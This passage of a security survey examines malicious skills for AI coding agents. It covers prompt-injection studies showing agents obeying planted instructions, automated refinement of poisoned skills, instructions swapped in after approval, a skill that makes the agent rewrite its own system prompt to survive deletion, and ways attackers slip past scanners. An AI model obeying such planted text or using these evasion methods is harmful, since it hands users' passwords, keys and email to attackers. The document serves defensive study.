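The columns use different sets of instructions and different models as judges, so small gaps between them mean little, but the gap for GPT-5.2 is large. Moving a malicious sentence to another place in the file was sometimes enough to make the model follow it. Changing the user's task made little difference. Larger models were not always more resistant, since Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, followed malicious instructions least often.

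Agents with no further guidance obeyed the situation-dependent instructions between 41% (Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the time. These figures overstate the problem, because nobody had told the agents that the action was wrong, and a user with a real backup server would want them to obey. The researchers therefore ran the same cases with a company policy in the system prompt that either approved or prohibited the action.

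A model that understood the policy would nearly always carry out actions the policy approved and almost never carry out those it prohibited. On average, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and a small version of GPT-5.1 carried out 43% of the approved actions and 26% of the prohibited ones, compared with 47% when there was no policy. Prohibition clearly helped, but approval did not make the models more likely to act. They seem to have responded partly to how suspicious an instruction looked, and only partly to whether the company had allowed it. A model that is only more suspicious would obey fewer attackers, but it would also refuse more legitimate work.

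The attacker can weaken a prohibition by also planting a sentence in the skill's description, which the model reads before the user's request. When the researchers did this, the same three models carried out 44% of the prohibited actions instead of 26%, almost as many as with no policy.

Moving the harmful part into a script also raised the attacker's success rate, from 54% to 72% for the instructions that depended on the situation and from 54% to 63% for the obviously harmful ones. In many cases the model ran the script without looking at it.

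### What the model's own resistance achieves

Some models stop clumsy attacks. Jia and colleagues tested four agents on malicious skills that people had published online, and only a small fraction of the hidden instructions worked. The agents refused some and ignored others. Many of these instructions had little to do with the task, so the agents may have ignored them as irrelevant rather than out of caution.

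Trend Micro also tested one of the skills that spread the Mac stealer. Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as malicious and refused to continue, while GPT-4o, a much older model, repeatedly reminded the user to install the fake driver, according to VPNCentral's *Malicious OpenClaw Skills Deploy Atomic macOS Stealer Through Fake Driver Prompts*. The test covered only one skill and two models, but it suggests that the choice of model can determine whether the user is asked to install the fake driver.

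However, an attacker can improve a clumsy skill, and SkillJect automates the work with three AI agents. The first writes a poisoned version of a normal skill, with the harmful code in a helper script and instructions that present the script as a routine part of the job. The second acts as the victim and carries out a task with the skill. The third checks the record of the victim's actions to see whether the script ran. If the victim refused or ignored the instruction, the first agent rewrites SKILL.md in response and tries again, leaving the script unchanged. Jia and colleagues found that skills refined this way succeeded substantially more often than plain insertions or earlier handwritten attacks. This suggests that most malicious skills found online fail more because attackers put little effort into them than because the agents are safe.

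An attacker can do all this testing in private before publishing anything. SkillJect also assumes that the attacker has no further influence after the user installs the skill. An attacker who can still update the skill can keep trying on real users.

The first versions of both papers appeared in February 2026, and the newest models SKILL-INJECT tested date from the end of 2025, so its percentages may be well out of date for the agents people use now. Newer models may be better at spotting an order to delete every file. It is less clear that they will do much better with the backup server, because judging that case takes information about the company that isn't in the skill. A better model also can't stop a program that runs before the model has read anything, as one of the fake ponytail copies did during installation.

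## How can instructions turn malicious after they have been approved?

A reviewer approves the text of a skill as it is during the review, but the agent follows whatever text is there when it later uses the skill. The review is evidence about that later text only if nothing has changed in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic version, an attacker swaps a file in the fraction of a second between a program checking that it is safe and opening it, whereas the gap between reviewing a skill and using it can last for months.

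An attacker can get a harmless skill approved and then change it, so the malicious version never has to pass that review. The model may still refuse to follow the new text, as Claude Opus 4.5 refused to go along with the fake driver. But if nobody reviews the change, the model's refusal and the limits on the agent's access are the only protections left.

Instructions can turn malicious after approval because people usually approve a name rather than the text it points to. The name might be a web address, a package in a registry, an entry in a settings file, or the owner and title of a repository. The text behind any of these can change later.

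### Scheduled fetch: Moltbook

To join Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, a user sent their agent a link to the site's skill file. The file contained instructions for the agent to save several documents on the user's computer and add an entry to its list of regular tasks. OpenClaw's Heartbeat feature makes the agent work through such a list from time to time. Under the new entry, if at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch a file from Moltbook's website, follow it, and record the time.

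A user could read the skill file before agreeing to it, and it might be harmless, but the user was also agreeing to every future version of the fetched file, which nobody could read in advance. Moltbook's home page showed 32,912 agents by 30 January 2026, when Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, wrote that "we better hope" the site's owner "never rug pulls or has their site compromised". Willison was warning about a risk in the design and didn't report any attack.

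Some OpenClaw users bought a separate computer for the agent so that a mistake could not destroy their main one. But Willison points out that they still connected the agent to their private email. A malicious Moltbook file could therefore have directed the agent to read or send that email, even on a separate computer.

### How many agents a short attack would reach

Suppose that 10,000 agents fetch an instruction file every four hours, each starting at a random time, and that an attacker keeps a malicious version on the server for 30 minutes. Thirty minutes is one eighth of four hours, so each agent has a one in eight chance of fetching the file during the attack. On average, the attacker would reach 1,250 agents, and about 95% of the time the number would be between 1,185 and 1,315.

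The same calculation works for other intervals. The table uses two durations from the attacks on ordinary software: 2 hours 32 minutes for the malicious LiteLLM versions, by PyPI's count, and 12 hours for the moved trivy-action tags.

| Malicious file is live for | Agents reached, fetching hourly | Fetching every 4 hours | Fetching daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5,000 | 1,250 | 208 |
| 2 hours 32 minutes | 10,000 | 6,333 | 1,056 |
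| 12 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Real agents probably don't fetch at random times. Many run on laptops that are asleep overnight, and under Moltbook's rule an agent that has been off for more than four hours is due to visit the site as soon as it is running again. An attacker who replaced the file at nine on a Monday morning could therefore reach far more than an eighth of them. But four hours was the minimum gap between visits, and longer gaps would reduce the number of agents reached. Some agents that fetched the file would also refuse to follow its instructions.

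Restoring the correct file after half an hour protects the agents that haven't fetched yet, but it does little for the 1,250 that have. Each of those checks again four hours after its last fetch, so it receives the corrected file between three and a half and four hours after the owner restores it. By then the attacker may already have the passwords. The malicious file could also have included an instruction to delete the Moltbook entry from the agent's task list, so the agent would never fetch the correction. This assumes that the agent accepts whatever the server sends, whereas the better update systems for ordinary software check signatures and expiry dates first.

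### Live reference: the brand-landingpage experiment

Moltbook's skill openly fetched new instructions. In an experiment published on 22 June 2026, AIR, the company that later described TrojanPony, disguised this step as routine software installation. Its skill, brand-landingpage, offered to interview the user about their brand and then design a web page with Stitch, a real Google tool. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026), which follows the experiment through the traces it left on GitHub, reports that AIR said the preparation took less than an hour.

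The skill file contained no harmful command. It told the agent to consult the documentation for Stitch's software kit before the interview, treat it as "the ground truth", and install the kit if it was missing. It also said not to bother the user with the technical details. Hoppe notes that an honest author would write much the same instructions for any new software kit. The only thing wrong was a link at the bottom of the file, which led to a lookalike domain owned by AIR rather than to Google's domain. At first, that link took visitors to the genuine Stitch documentation, so a reviewer who clicked it would have found what they expected.

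To make the skill look trustworthy, AIR then submitted it to a marketplace repository with around 36,000 stars and 156 skills. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and anyone who found it there saw the stars that other people's work had earned. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who were unlikely to know the address of Google's documentation.

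Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those built into skills.sh. One of these verdicts is public in Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), which records a "Pass" and a risk level of "SAFE" on 2 May. The analysis lists the skill's instruction to install the Stitch kit under external downloads, but contains no comment on the domain. These scanners examine the files in the package, and those files were harmless.

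Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page contained instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used these messages to count the agents it had reached.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News warns that these figures come only from AIR, which was about to launch a managed skill marketplace and promoted it at the end of its report. AIR is also the only source for the claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. There is more independent evidence for the method, because Hoppe could examine the submission to the marketplace, the maintainers' review and the skill file, which was still on GitHub on 23 September, three months after AIR published its experiment. Even if AIR reached far fewer agents than it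 says, the scanners still passed a skill whose instructions AIR could rewrite at will.

Criminals also keep the harmful part outside the skill. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes a campaign of more than 40 ClawHub skills. The makers had previously put disguised malicious code directly into SKILL.md, but they moved the malware to convincing fake websites and used the skills only to lead people there. This got the skills past VirusTotal, a service ClawHub uses to check them for known malware.

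### A later version of the same package: postmark-mcp

AIR changed a page that the skill linked to, but a package's publisher can change the package itself by releasing a new version. postmark-mcp was an MCP server on npm that let agents send email through the commercial service Postmark. An independent developer had published it, and Postmark later said it had no connection with the package. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that the first 15 versions had worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and internal documents.

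A more resistant model would not have helped, because the model never received any text that it could have refused. The added line ran inside the server, and the description of the email tool stayed the same. The agent asked the server to send an email, and the server reported that it had.

Koi estimated that 300 organisations were affected. It based this on npm's count of about 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth of these were in active use. The package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted the developer. This prevented new installations, but copies already running continued to forward email until their owners removed them.

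### Skills that waited a week: the Paperclip clones

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a July 2026 campaign that used the same approach with skills. On 2 July an attacker using the GitHub account karli-paperclip registered an organisation with nearly the same name as the makers of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire repository, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills, which were identical to the real ones, were on skills.sh, where one already showed 2,264 installations.

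On 6 July the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository but left the skills alone. The skills changed on 11 July, when the attacker added a harmful installation guide in seven places. The guide told agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. That program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, and sent back what it found. The guide also presented the attacker's version of Paperclip as the only supported one and warned agents not to use the genuine package.

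A reader who opened only the main skill files would have seen descriptions of legitimate tasks. The agent was supposed to open the guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting, and several of the skills pointed to another skill, which pointed to the guide. Agent Skills encourages authors to split long instructions into separate files like this, so the structure looked normal. The program was on a server, not in the repository, and the attacker could replace it at any time.

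By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations across the family. Zenity Labs says this total doesn't represent unique users. Several of the skills had individual counts close to 300,000, and because the skills shared a repository and referred to one another, many people probably installed the whole set. If so, 300,000 is a better guide to how often people installed it. Neither number measures how many people became victims.

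Most people seem to have installed the skills after they had become malicious, although The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* says that the attackers waited for downloads to accumulate before they struck. On 11 July, the day of the change, the registry's list of trending skills showed 46,600 installations across six of the skills, a small fraction of the final total. The clean week mattered mainly because it gave the skills a record and a place on the trending list, which then brought in far more users. For the early users, an update turned a harmless skill into a dangerous one. Later users could have found the guide by reading every file, but they had no reason to distrust a skill that so many others had apparently installed.

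The same attacker also uploaded two Python packages with similar malware to PyPI, on 13 and 20 July. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks. Many people and automated tools check PyPI for malicious code, which both packages contained. The skills contained an English installation guide that included a command, and fewer people were checking skills.

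Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Copies may remain in other repositories, in catalogues that collect skills from elsewhere, and on users' machines, where users have to remove them themselves. Zenity Labs advises users to treat the agent and its computer as compromised if the malicious program ran. If they can't rule out that it ran, it advises them to replace any passwords and keys the program could have read.

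Removing a malicious skill can be even harder. Zenity (2026) describes a different skill that contained instructions for the agent to edit its own system prompt, so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Another malicious skill went undetected for several months, was installed more than 250,000 times, and became one of the 150 most popular on its registry.

### Approval that outlived the content: Cursor

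Users of the code editor Cursor had reason to think it was asking them to approve changes, whereas users of postmark-mcp and the Paperclip clones had not agreed to review every change. A project in Cursor can include a settings file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve a server before first running its command. Check Point Research found that Cursor then recorded the server's name in the file but didn't check whether the command had changed.

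An attacker who could edit a shared project could therefore add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with a malicious one under the same name. Once the colleague downloaded the latest version, Cursor ran the new command, without asking, each time the colleague opened the project. Check Point named the flaw MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136). Its researchers demonstrated the attack but did not report any victims.

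Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, released in July 2025. Any change to the settings file now requires a new approval, even if it only adds a space. Tying approval to the text instead of the name is the right principle, but the check covers only the text in that file. For example, an approved command might run the newest version of postmark-mcp on npm. When the developer releases version 1.0.16, the command stays the same, so Cursor runs a different program without requiring a new approval.

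Huang and colleagues counted about nine commits per skill in their sample. If each commit needed approval, someone with 30 skills like those could face some 270 requests, most of them for harmless edits. People who see that many requests will probably stop reading them. Showing only the changed lines would make each request quicker to judge, but a short edit can still be dangerous, as it was in postmark-mcp.

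### Change of owner: repository takeover

In all these cases, the person who made the malicious change already had the right to edit the content. An attacker can also acquire that right later. The maintainer of event-stream gave it to a volunteer, but GitHub's handling of renamed accounts can let an attacker take control without such a handover.

When a GitHub user renames their account, GitHub redirects each repository's old address to its new one. Anyone can then register the old account name. If a stranger registers it and creates a repository with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and the old address leads to the stranger's files. GitHub blocks this for repositories that had enough downloads before the rename, so less popular ones are at risk. The original owner may still be working on the project under the new account name and notice nothing.

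Registries that store only a skill's address expose their users to this problem. skills.sh and another catalogue, SkillsDirectory, send the installing software to GitHub to fetch a skill, while ClawHub keeps and distributes its own copies. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports 121 listed skills whose addresses depended on forwarding and that a stranger could take over. All were in seven repositories. skills.sh listed 77 and SkillsDirectory the other 44.

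The researchers did not take over any of these repositories, although the paper describes its demonstration as "hijacking". They registered the old account names and entered the old repository titles to see whether GitHub would accept them, but stopped before creating any repositories. The forwarding therefore kept working, and users still received the real skills. The researchers have kept the account names so that nobody else can use them. They also reported the problem to the affected platforms and recommended that registries store their own copies of skills, as ClawHub does.

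An attack on these skills would have affected few people. Those on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. People who already had a copy would have been safe until they updated or reinstalled it. But 121 is a minimum, because Holzbauer and colleagues had to register each account by hand and so checked only repositories with at least five stars.

AIR has published much larger figures for an attack it calls SkillJacking. *Plugin4Shell*, AIR's September 2026 post about a way around commit pins, sums up the company's earlier work and says that 925 skills "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" by "taking over the repositories behind them", affecting 134,000 agents. Most likely, AIR's own researchers took over the repositories or established that they could. Although the wording suggests real takeovers, the summary presents SkillJacking as something that AIR "showed",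 next to the brand-landingpage experiment, and doesn't name an attacker or mention any malicious instructions reaching a user. As with the 26,000 agents, the figures are AIR's own.

The larger total is plausible because the number of published skills grew quickly in 2026, and a search that included repositories with fewer than five stars would find more of them. The two studies show that criminals could have taken over a skill's repository in this way, and that the registries' own listings would then have directed users to the attacker's files. Neither study is evidence that criminals have done this.

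Web domains can cause the same problem without any change of account. Authors often put a made-up address in an example for the reader to replace, but sometimes the domain is real and belongs to a stranger. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found such domains in the 349 skills and in 359,000 files on GitHub. The domains sent only some visitors to scams and hid this from others, so a reviewer who tested a link might have seen nothing wrong. These redirects actually happened, unlike the takeovers, which Holzbauer and colleagues stopped short of carrying out. Storing copies of the skills in the registry would not have helped, because the copies would contain the same addresses.

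## How common are malicious skills, and can scanners find them?

In two large surveys of public skills, researchers confirmed about one in 375 and one in 630 as malicious. An audit of one registry during an attack found that one in eight were malicious. Automated scanners can catch most malicious skills that resemble earlier attacks, but AIR's brand-landingpage skill passed every scanner AIR tried. The scanners that best detect harmful instructions in plain English also flag many harmless skills, so a registry that blocked everything they flagged would lose much of its catalogue.

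### Why the counts differ so much

Koi Security's audit of ClawHub at the start of February 2026 found the highest rate of malicious skills. Three days later, the security company Snyk (2026) scanned skills from ClawHub and skills.sh and confirmed far fewer malicious ones. Two academic studies searched more widely. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two catalogues that index GitHub. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered seven registries, including ClawHub and skills.sh.

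| Survey | Date | Registries | Method | Confirmed malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 1–2 February 2026 | ClawHub | Audit of every skill | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 5 February 2026 | ClawHub, skills.sh | Scanner, then human review | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Early 2026 | Seven registries | Combined code and text analysis, then human review | 400 of 150,108 | 0.27% |
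| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | Pattern search, trial runs, then human review | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |

Koi's rate is so high mainly because of one campaign, ClawHavoc, to which Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found. Excluding those, 6 of the remaining 2,522 skills were malicious, or 0.24%, which is close to the academic figures. Six is too few for a precise estimate, but it suggests that ClawHub's rate of malicious skills was low apart from ClawHavoc.

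The number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because a few people can produce many of them. In the sample from Liu and colleagues, a single actor made 54% of the malicious skills by reusing one template under the names of well-known brands. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, recovered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and its history, and two accounts had published 569 of them.

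Snyk's lower rate is harder to explain, since Snyk scanned much of the same registry only days after Koi. Some of the malicious skills had probably been removed by then, and only 8 of the 76 that Snyk confirmed were still available when it published. Snyk may also have missed some, because its researchers reviewed only hundreds of the 3,984 skills by hand. Its automatic check for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of ClawHub skills, close to Koi's rate, although some of those alarms must have been false.

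The rate of malicious skills also varies by registry. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 from ClawHub (0.6%) but only 7 among 30,789 from skills.sh (0.02%). The skills.sh figure is a poor guide to the current risk there because it predates the Paperclip clones and TrojanPony, which both reached that registry from July onwards.

Liu and colleagues describe their count of malicious skills as a lower bound. They ran each suspicious skill for at most 60 seconds and did not confirm 4,130 candidates as malicious. Two of the researchers reviewed a tenth of these by hand and found that 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If the same share held for all 4,130, it would add about 78 malicious skills and raise the overall rate to 0.24%. Another 93% of the reviewed skills contained triggers that had not fired within the minute. A dormant trigger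 isn't proof of malice, but if even a tenth of the unconfirmed skills with such triggers were malicious, the total number of malicious skills would more than triple.

There is also some reason to doubt the original count of 157. Wang and colleagues could retrieve only 57 of these skills, and when they reran the published detection software on them, it detected 6. The skills, or the servers they contacted, may have changed since the original count. However, the registries did their own review of the reports and removed 147 of the 157 skills within 30 days, which supports the original count.

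None of these surveys measures how many people were exposed. The Paperclip clones had a very high installation count, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports only dozens of them, so they would have barely raised the share of malicious skills in a large survey. A large sample can also be unrepresentative. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) refers to an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills, but people may be more likely to submit a skill that already looks suspicious, which would inflate the malicious share.

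Most of the confirmed malicious skills use familiar malware techniques. Of the 703 that Guo and colleagues collected, 607 told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, as ClawHavoc did. Only 12 targeted the agent itself, for example by rewriting its goals or forcing it to give one fixed reply. A scanner that recognises fake prerequisites will therefore appear to work very well until attackers switch to another method.

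### Malicious skills and merely flawed ones

Some widely quoted figures are much larger because they count skills with security flaws as well as malicious ones. Snyk found at least one security flaw, of any severity, in 1,467 skills, 36.8% of those it scanned. These flaws include passwords left in the file by mistake and instructions to read outside web pages, which is often the whole purpose of the skill. Snyk found a critical flaw in 534 skills (13.4%) and confirmed malicious content in 76. In its headline, Snyk nevertheless described the total as "1467 Malicious Payloads", and Wang and colleagues repeat that wording.

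A malicious skill is designed to attack the user, whereas a flawed one may let someone else do so. The author of a flawed skill can repair it, but a registry should remove a malicious skill and warn everyone who installed it. Counting both as malicious would overstate the share of malicious skills in Snyk's sample, putting it at more than a third.

Registries' own scanners give still higher figures. In March 2026, ClawHub's checks marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the share of skills flagged by individual scanners ranged from 3.8%, for the security company Socket's scanner on skills.sh, to 41.9%, for OpenClaw's own scanner on ClawHub. The scanners also disagreed about which skills were bad. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and just 33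 by all five. Some disagreement is natural because the scanners look for different things, but a user learns very little from a single warning.

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that most of the warnings were false because scanners examine a skill without the software project around it. For example, a skill that logs in to a company's servers looks alarming on its own but ordinary in that company's repository. The researchers randomly sampled 2,887 skill-repository pairs from the skills that both Cisco's scanner and an analysis by GPT-5.3 had rated as risky. A model judged whether each repository's code and documentation fitted the skill's stated purpose, and the researchers scored the repository's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) involved a repository that looked suspicious and was not a security tool.

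This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but 0.52% is not the share of flagged skills that are malicious. The sample left out ClawHub, where the largest known campaign took place, because skills there have no GitHub repository to compare with. The method also measures the repository more than the skill, so the Paperclip clones and the established repositories that TrojanPony infected would probably have scored well. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and found all of them harmless, but a sample of 18 would usually miss a problem that affects one in a hundred repositories.

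### How scanners examine a skill

Wang and colleagues give an example of what a scanner has to detect. A skill offers to help with remote-access problems. Its SKILL.md tells the agent to bundle diagnostic information, a settings file adds the user's cloud passwords to the bundle, and a script sends the bundle to a server. IT departments use tools that do each of these things. The skill is malicious because it sends the passwords to a stranger, and no single file shows that.

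Pattern matching, the simplest method, compares each file with a list of suspicious expressions, such as text encoded to hide its meaning or commands that read password files. It is fast and can show the reviewer exactly which line it flagged. In the example, it might flag both the password file and the upload, but it would flag the same two things in a legitimate backup tool. It can also miss an instruction to send the passwords if its wording isn't on the list.

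In model-based reading, a language model reads the whole skill. VirusTotal (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which starts with SKILL.md and continues to the scripts and other files it mentions. The model summarises what the skill does rather than what it is claimed to do, including whether it downloads outside code, reads sensitive data or tries to make the agent act unsafely. A model can recognise a request however it is worded and can connect the three files in the example. But an attacker can also use prompt injection against the scanner's model, adding sentences meant to make it classify the skill as safe.

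MalSkills, the system built by Wang and colleagues, combines the two. It works in three steps:

1. A parser with 2,665 rules finds sensitive operations in the code, such as reading a file or contacting a server. A language model looks for the same operations in the English instructions.
2. The system builds a graph of how data moves between the operations. In the example, the graph connects the password file to the bundle and the bundle to the upload.
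3. The system compares the graph with known attack patterns, and a model judges whether the connected steps make sense for the skill's purpose.

MalSkills caught 92 of 100 known malicious skills and raised false alarms on 5 of 100 popular harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, the best of the five existing tools in the comparison, caught 93 but raised 22 false alarms. The researchers also tested MalSkills with individual parts removed. Without the model's final judgement, false alarms rose from 5 to 49. Without the parser, which finds the evidence for the model to judge, the system caught only 27 malicious skills. Removing the attack patterns did not change the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, the full system caught 70 malicious skills instead of 92.

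A scanner can run a skill instead of reading it, using a sandbox, an environment cut off from the user's real files. Liu and colleagues first used 14 patterns and a model to reduce their 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate three to five times with different inputs, in a sandbox containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded every file opened, program started and server contacted. If a fake password left the sandbox, they had direct evidence of theft. They found 762 skills that did something suspicious, compared the behaviour of each with its documentation, and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that handle passwords or test security.

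A trial run can miss malicious behavior because a skill may wait for a certain date or a second session, or may detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful. The result can also depend on the agent that runs the skill. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave two models malicious skills in a sandbox containing a marked fake password. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the password away in 1 of 150 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236, though the rates aren't directly comparable because the models didn't receive identical sets of skills. A registry that tested skills only with a cautious agent could still approve one that would steal from users of a more obedient agent. Repeating the runs with several agents would reduce this problem but cost more.

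### How scanners perform on benchmarks

Until mid-2026, most scanner makers tested their products on their own private samples. Snyk, for instance, reported that its most serious checks caught 90 to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills from skills.sh. But Snyk had based those checks on behaviour seen in real malicious skills, so the test could not measure how well they would detect new kinds of attack.

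Guo and colleagues built a much broader test with 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The malicious set included the 703 from ClawHub, and most of the rest came from a language model that no longer refused harmful requests. The model inserted known attacks into copies of real skills, covering 108 combinations of attack, purpose and hiding place. A coding agent then ran all 3,757 of these skills in a sandbox, and the researchers kept 3,214. They checked attacks that used code for direct traces, such as a connection to the attacker's server. A second model judged the agent's answers to attacks that used only text, and the researchers also kept skills that the agent had recognised as malicious and refused. Some of the text attacks may therefore never have worked on any agent.

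The table shows six of the 12 scanner configurations that Guo and colleagues tested on this collection.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, rules and model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

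The three scanners at the top use language models to judge skills. They catch most attacks, but they also flag many harmless skills that install helpers, run commands or ask for passwords. The scanners at the bottom rarely raise false alarms but miss most of the attacks. VirusTotal's four false alarms make it look slightly more accurate than it is, because the harmless skills were ClawHub's most downloaded and had all passed the registry's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

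Nearly every scanner had more trouble detecting attacks written only as text. Cisco's rules caught 47% of attacks hidden in code but 19% of those in text, and AI-Infra-Guard caught 99% and 75%, respectively. Sentry's full version caught 97.6% of the text attacks, but it also flagged almost a quarter of harmless skills.

The ranking changed completely on the 703 real malicious skills. VirusTotal caught 88% of them, up from 22% on the full collection, and Snyk caught 77%. The fake prerequisites explain the change, because VirusTotal recognised 99% of the skills that used them to deliver malware. It recognised only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords directly. A registry could reasonably have chosen VirusTotal to stop another ClawHavoc, but it would have been poorly protected against almost any other kind of attack.

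Scanners built for ordinary software worked poorly on skills. GuardDog, which looks for malicious packages on registries like npm and PyPI, caught 15% of the malicious skills. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97%, but it also flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 harmless ones. Tools designed to detect prompt injection look for suspicious text, which software scanners can miss, but not for suspicious programs. One of them, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill in the collection. Combining a tool of each kind caught more attacks but also produced more false alarms. Neither tool could connect an instruction in SKILL.md with what a script did later.

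Chen and colleagues tested a more elaborate form of rule-based analysis on its own. Their SkillsMetric scores a skill for suspicious expressions, unusual statistics that suggest disguised data, movement of sensitive data towards the network, odd combinations of software libraries, and differences between the skill's declarations and what its code does. It caught 62% of 266 malicious skills made for the test and raised about 96 false alarms on 2,000 real skills assumed to be harmless.

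How well SkillsMetric detected malicious skills depended heavily on the type of attack. It caught 26 of 28 skills that stole data, but only 8 of 29 that downloaded a script from elsewhere and 5 of 12 that used prompt injection. It caught none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files. These skills use the same delete command as a legitimate clean-up tool and differ only in which folder they delete. The samples are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but chance is unlikely to explain why it missed all 11.

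### What a false alarm rate means when attacks are rare

A scanner whose false alarm rate looks tolerable on a balanced benchmark can be useless in a real registry, where nearly all skills are harmless. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills and 200 are malicious, in line with the academic surveys. At the rates in the table, Sentry's full version would catch 197 of the 200 but also flag about 23,000 harmless skills, so reviewers would have to read about 120 flagged skills for each malicious one. VirusTotal would flag only about 140 skills, roughly 43 of them malicious, but would miss the other 157 malicious skills.

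This calculation probably overestimates false alarms. ClawHub's popular skills are a hard test because 44% of the skills on ClawHub contain scripts, compared with 12 to 16% elsewhere, and scripts contain more that a scanner might flag. Wang and colleagues found a lower false alarm rate across their full collection of 150,108 skills than in their benchmark. MalSkills wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless skills in the benchmark, a rate that would have produced about 7,500 false alarms across the full collection. It flagged only 620 skills there, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious, so 220 alarms were false and nearly two in three were correct. Nobody knows how many of the 149,488 skills it did not flag were malicious.

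Users can still get many warnings about software they have good reason to trust. In September 2026, NVIDIA released SkillSpector, a scanner with 71 patterns. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran it without a language model on six skills that the company Workloft had written and 47 that came with its everyday tools. The scanner cleared Workloft's own six, but it flagged 39 of the 53 and marked 15 "do not install". These 15 were almost all official plugins from the tools' makers, and one was a skill for creating skills. Churchill notes that if Workloft had used the scanner to block installations, it would have lost half its standard toolkit. Users who often see such warnings may start to ignore them all, including correct ones.

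### What attackers can keep out of a scanner's view

Some attackers hide instructions from human reviewers by writing them in invisible characters. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrates this by adding invisible text to a real skill from OpenAI. Some versions of Gemini, Claude and Grok can read this text and treat it as an instruction. Attackers can also hide instructions in comments, which disappear when a website displays the file as a formatted page. Software can easily find both kinds of hidden text because they are still in the file. A registry could reject invisible characters of this type, since hardly any legitimate skill needs them.

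Hidden text seems to be uncommon so far. Liu and colleagues found 16 instances among the 632 problems they recorded in 157 malicious skills. Attackers more often left the harmful function out of the description. 115 of the 157 skills did something that their documentation gave no hint of, most often contacting an undisclosed server. A reviewer who reads only the public description would miss this, but one who compares it with a trial run might notice.

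An attack split across several skills is harder to counter. One skill might collect a project's settings into a file, and another might upload that file as part of an error report. Each passes inspection because it does nothing harmful alone, and the theft happens only when an agent uses both. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* tests such attacks on OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex. According to SnipVote's *Skill cascading attacks evade agent scanners across 213 test cases* (2026), the paper's 213 working examples got past both scanners that check one skill at a time and monitoring while the agent was running.

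A registry can't test every combination of skills, because 100,000 skills make about five billion pairs. The user's own agent could check every pair whenever the user adds a skill, since 30 installed skills make only 435 pairs. The attacker also has to get the same person to install both skills, which limits the attack unless the skills come in one plugin or recommend each other, as the Paperclip clones did.

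The harmful part may also be outside the package. AIR's brand-landingpage and the ClawHub skills that OpenSourceMalware found leading users to fake websites both relied on this. A scanner that follows the links may still miss the harmful part, because the attacker can send the scanner something harmless. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* describes skills whose malicious purpose appeared only two or more steps after the first file. One group posed as debugging helpers, then downloaded scripts that led to the theft of login keys and the installation of a cryptocurrency miner.

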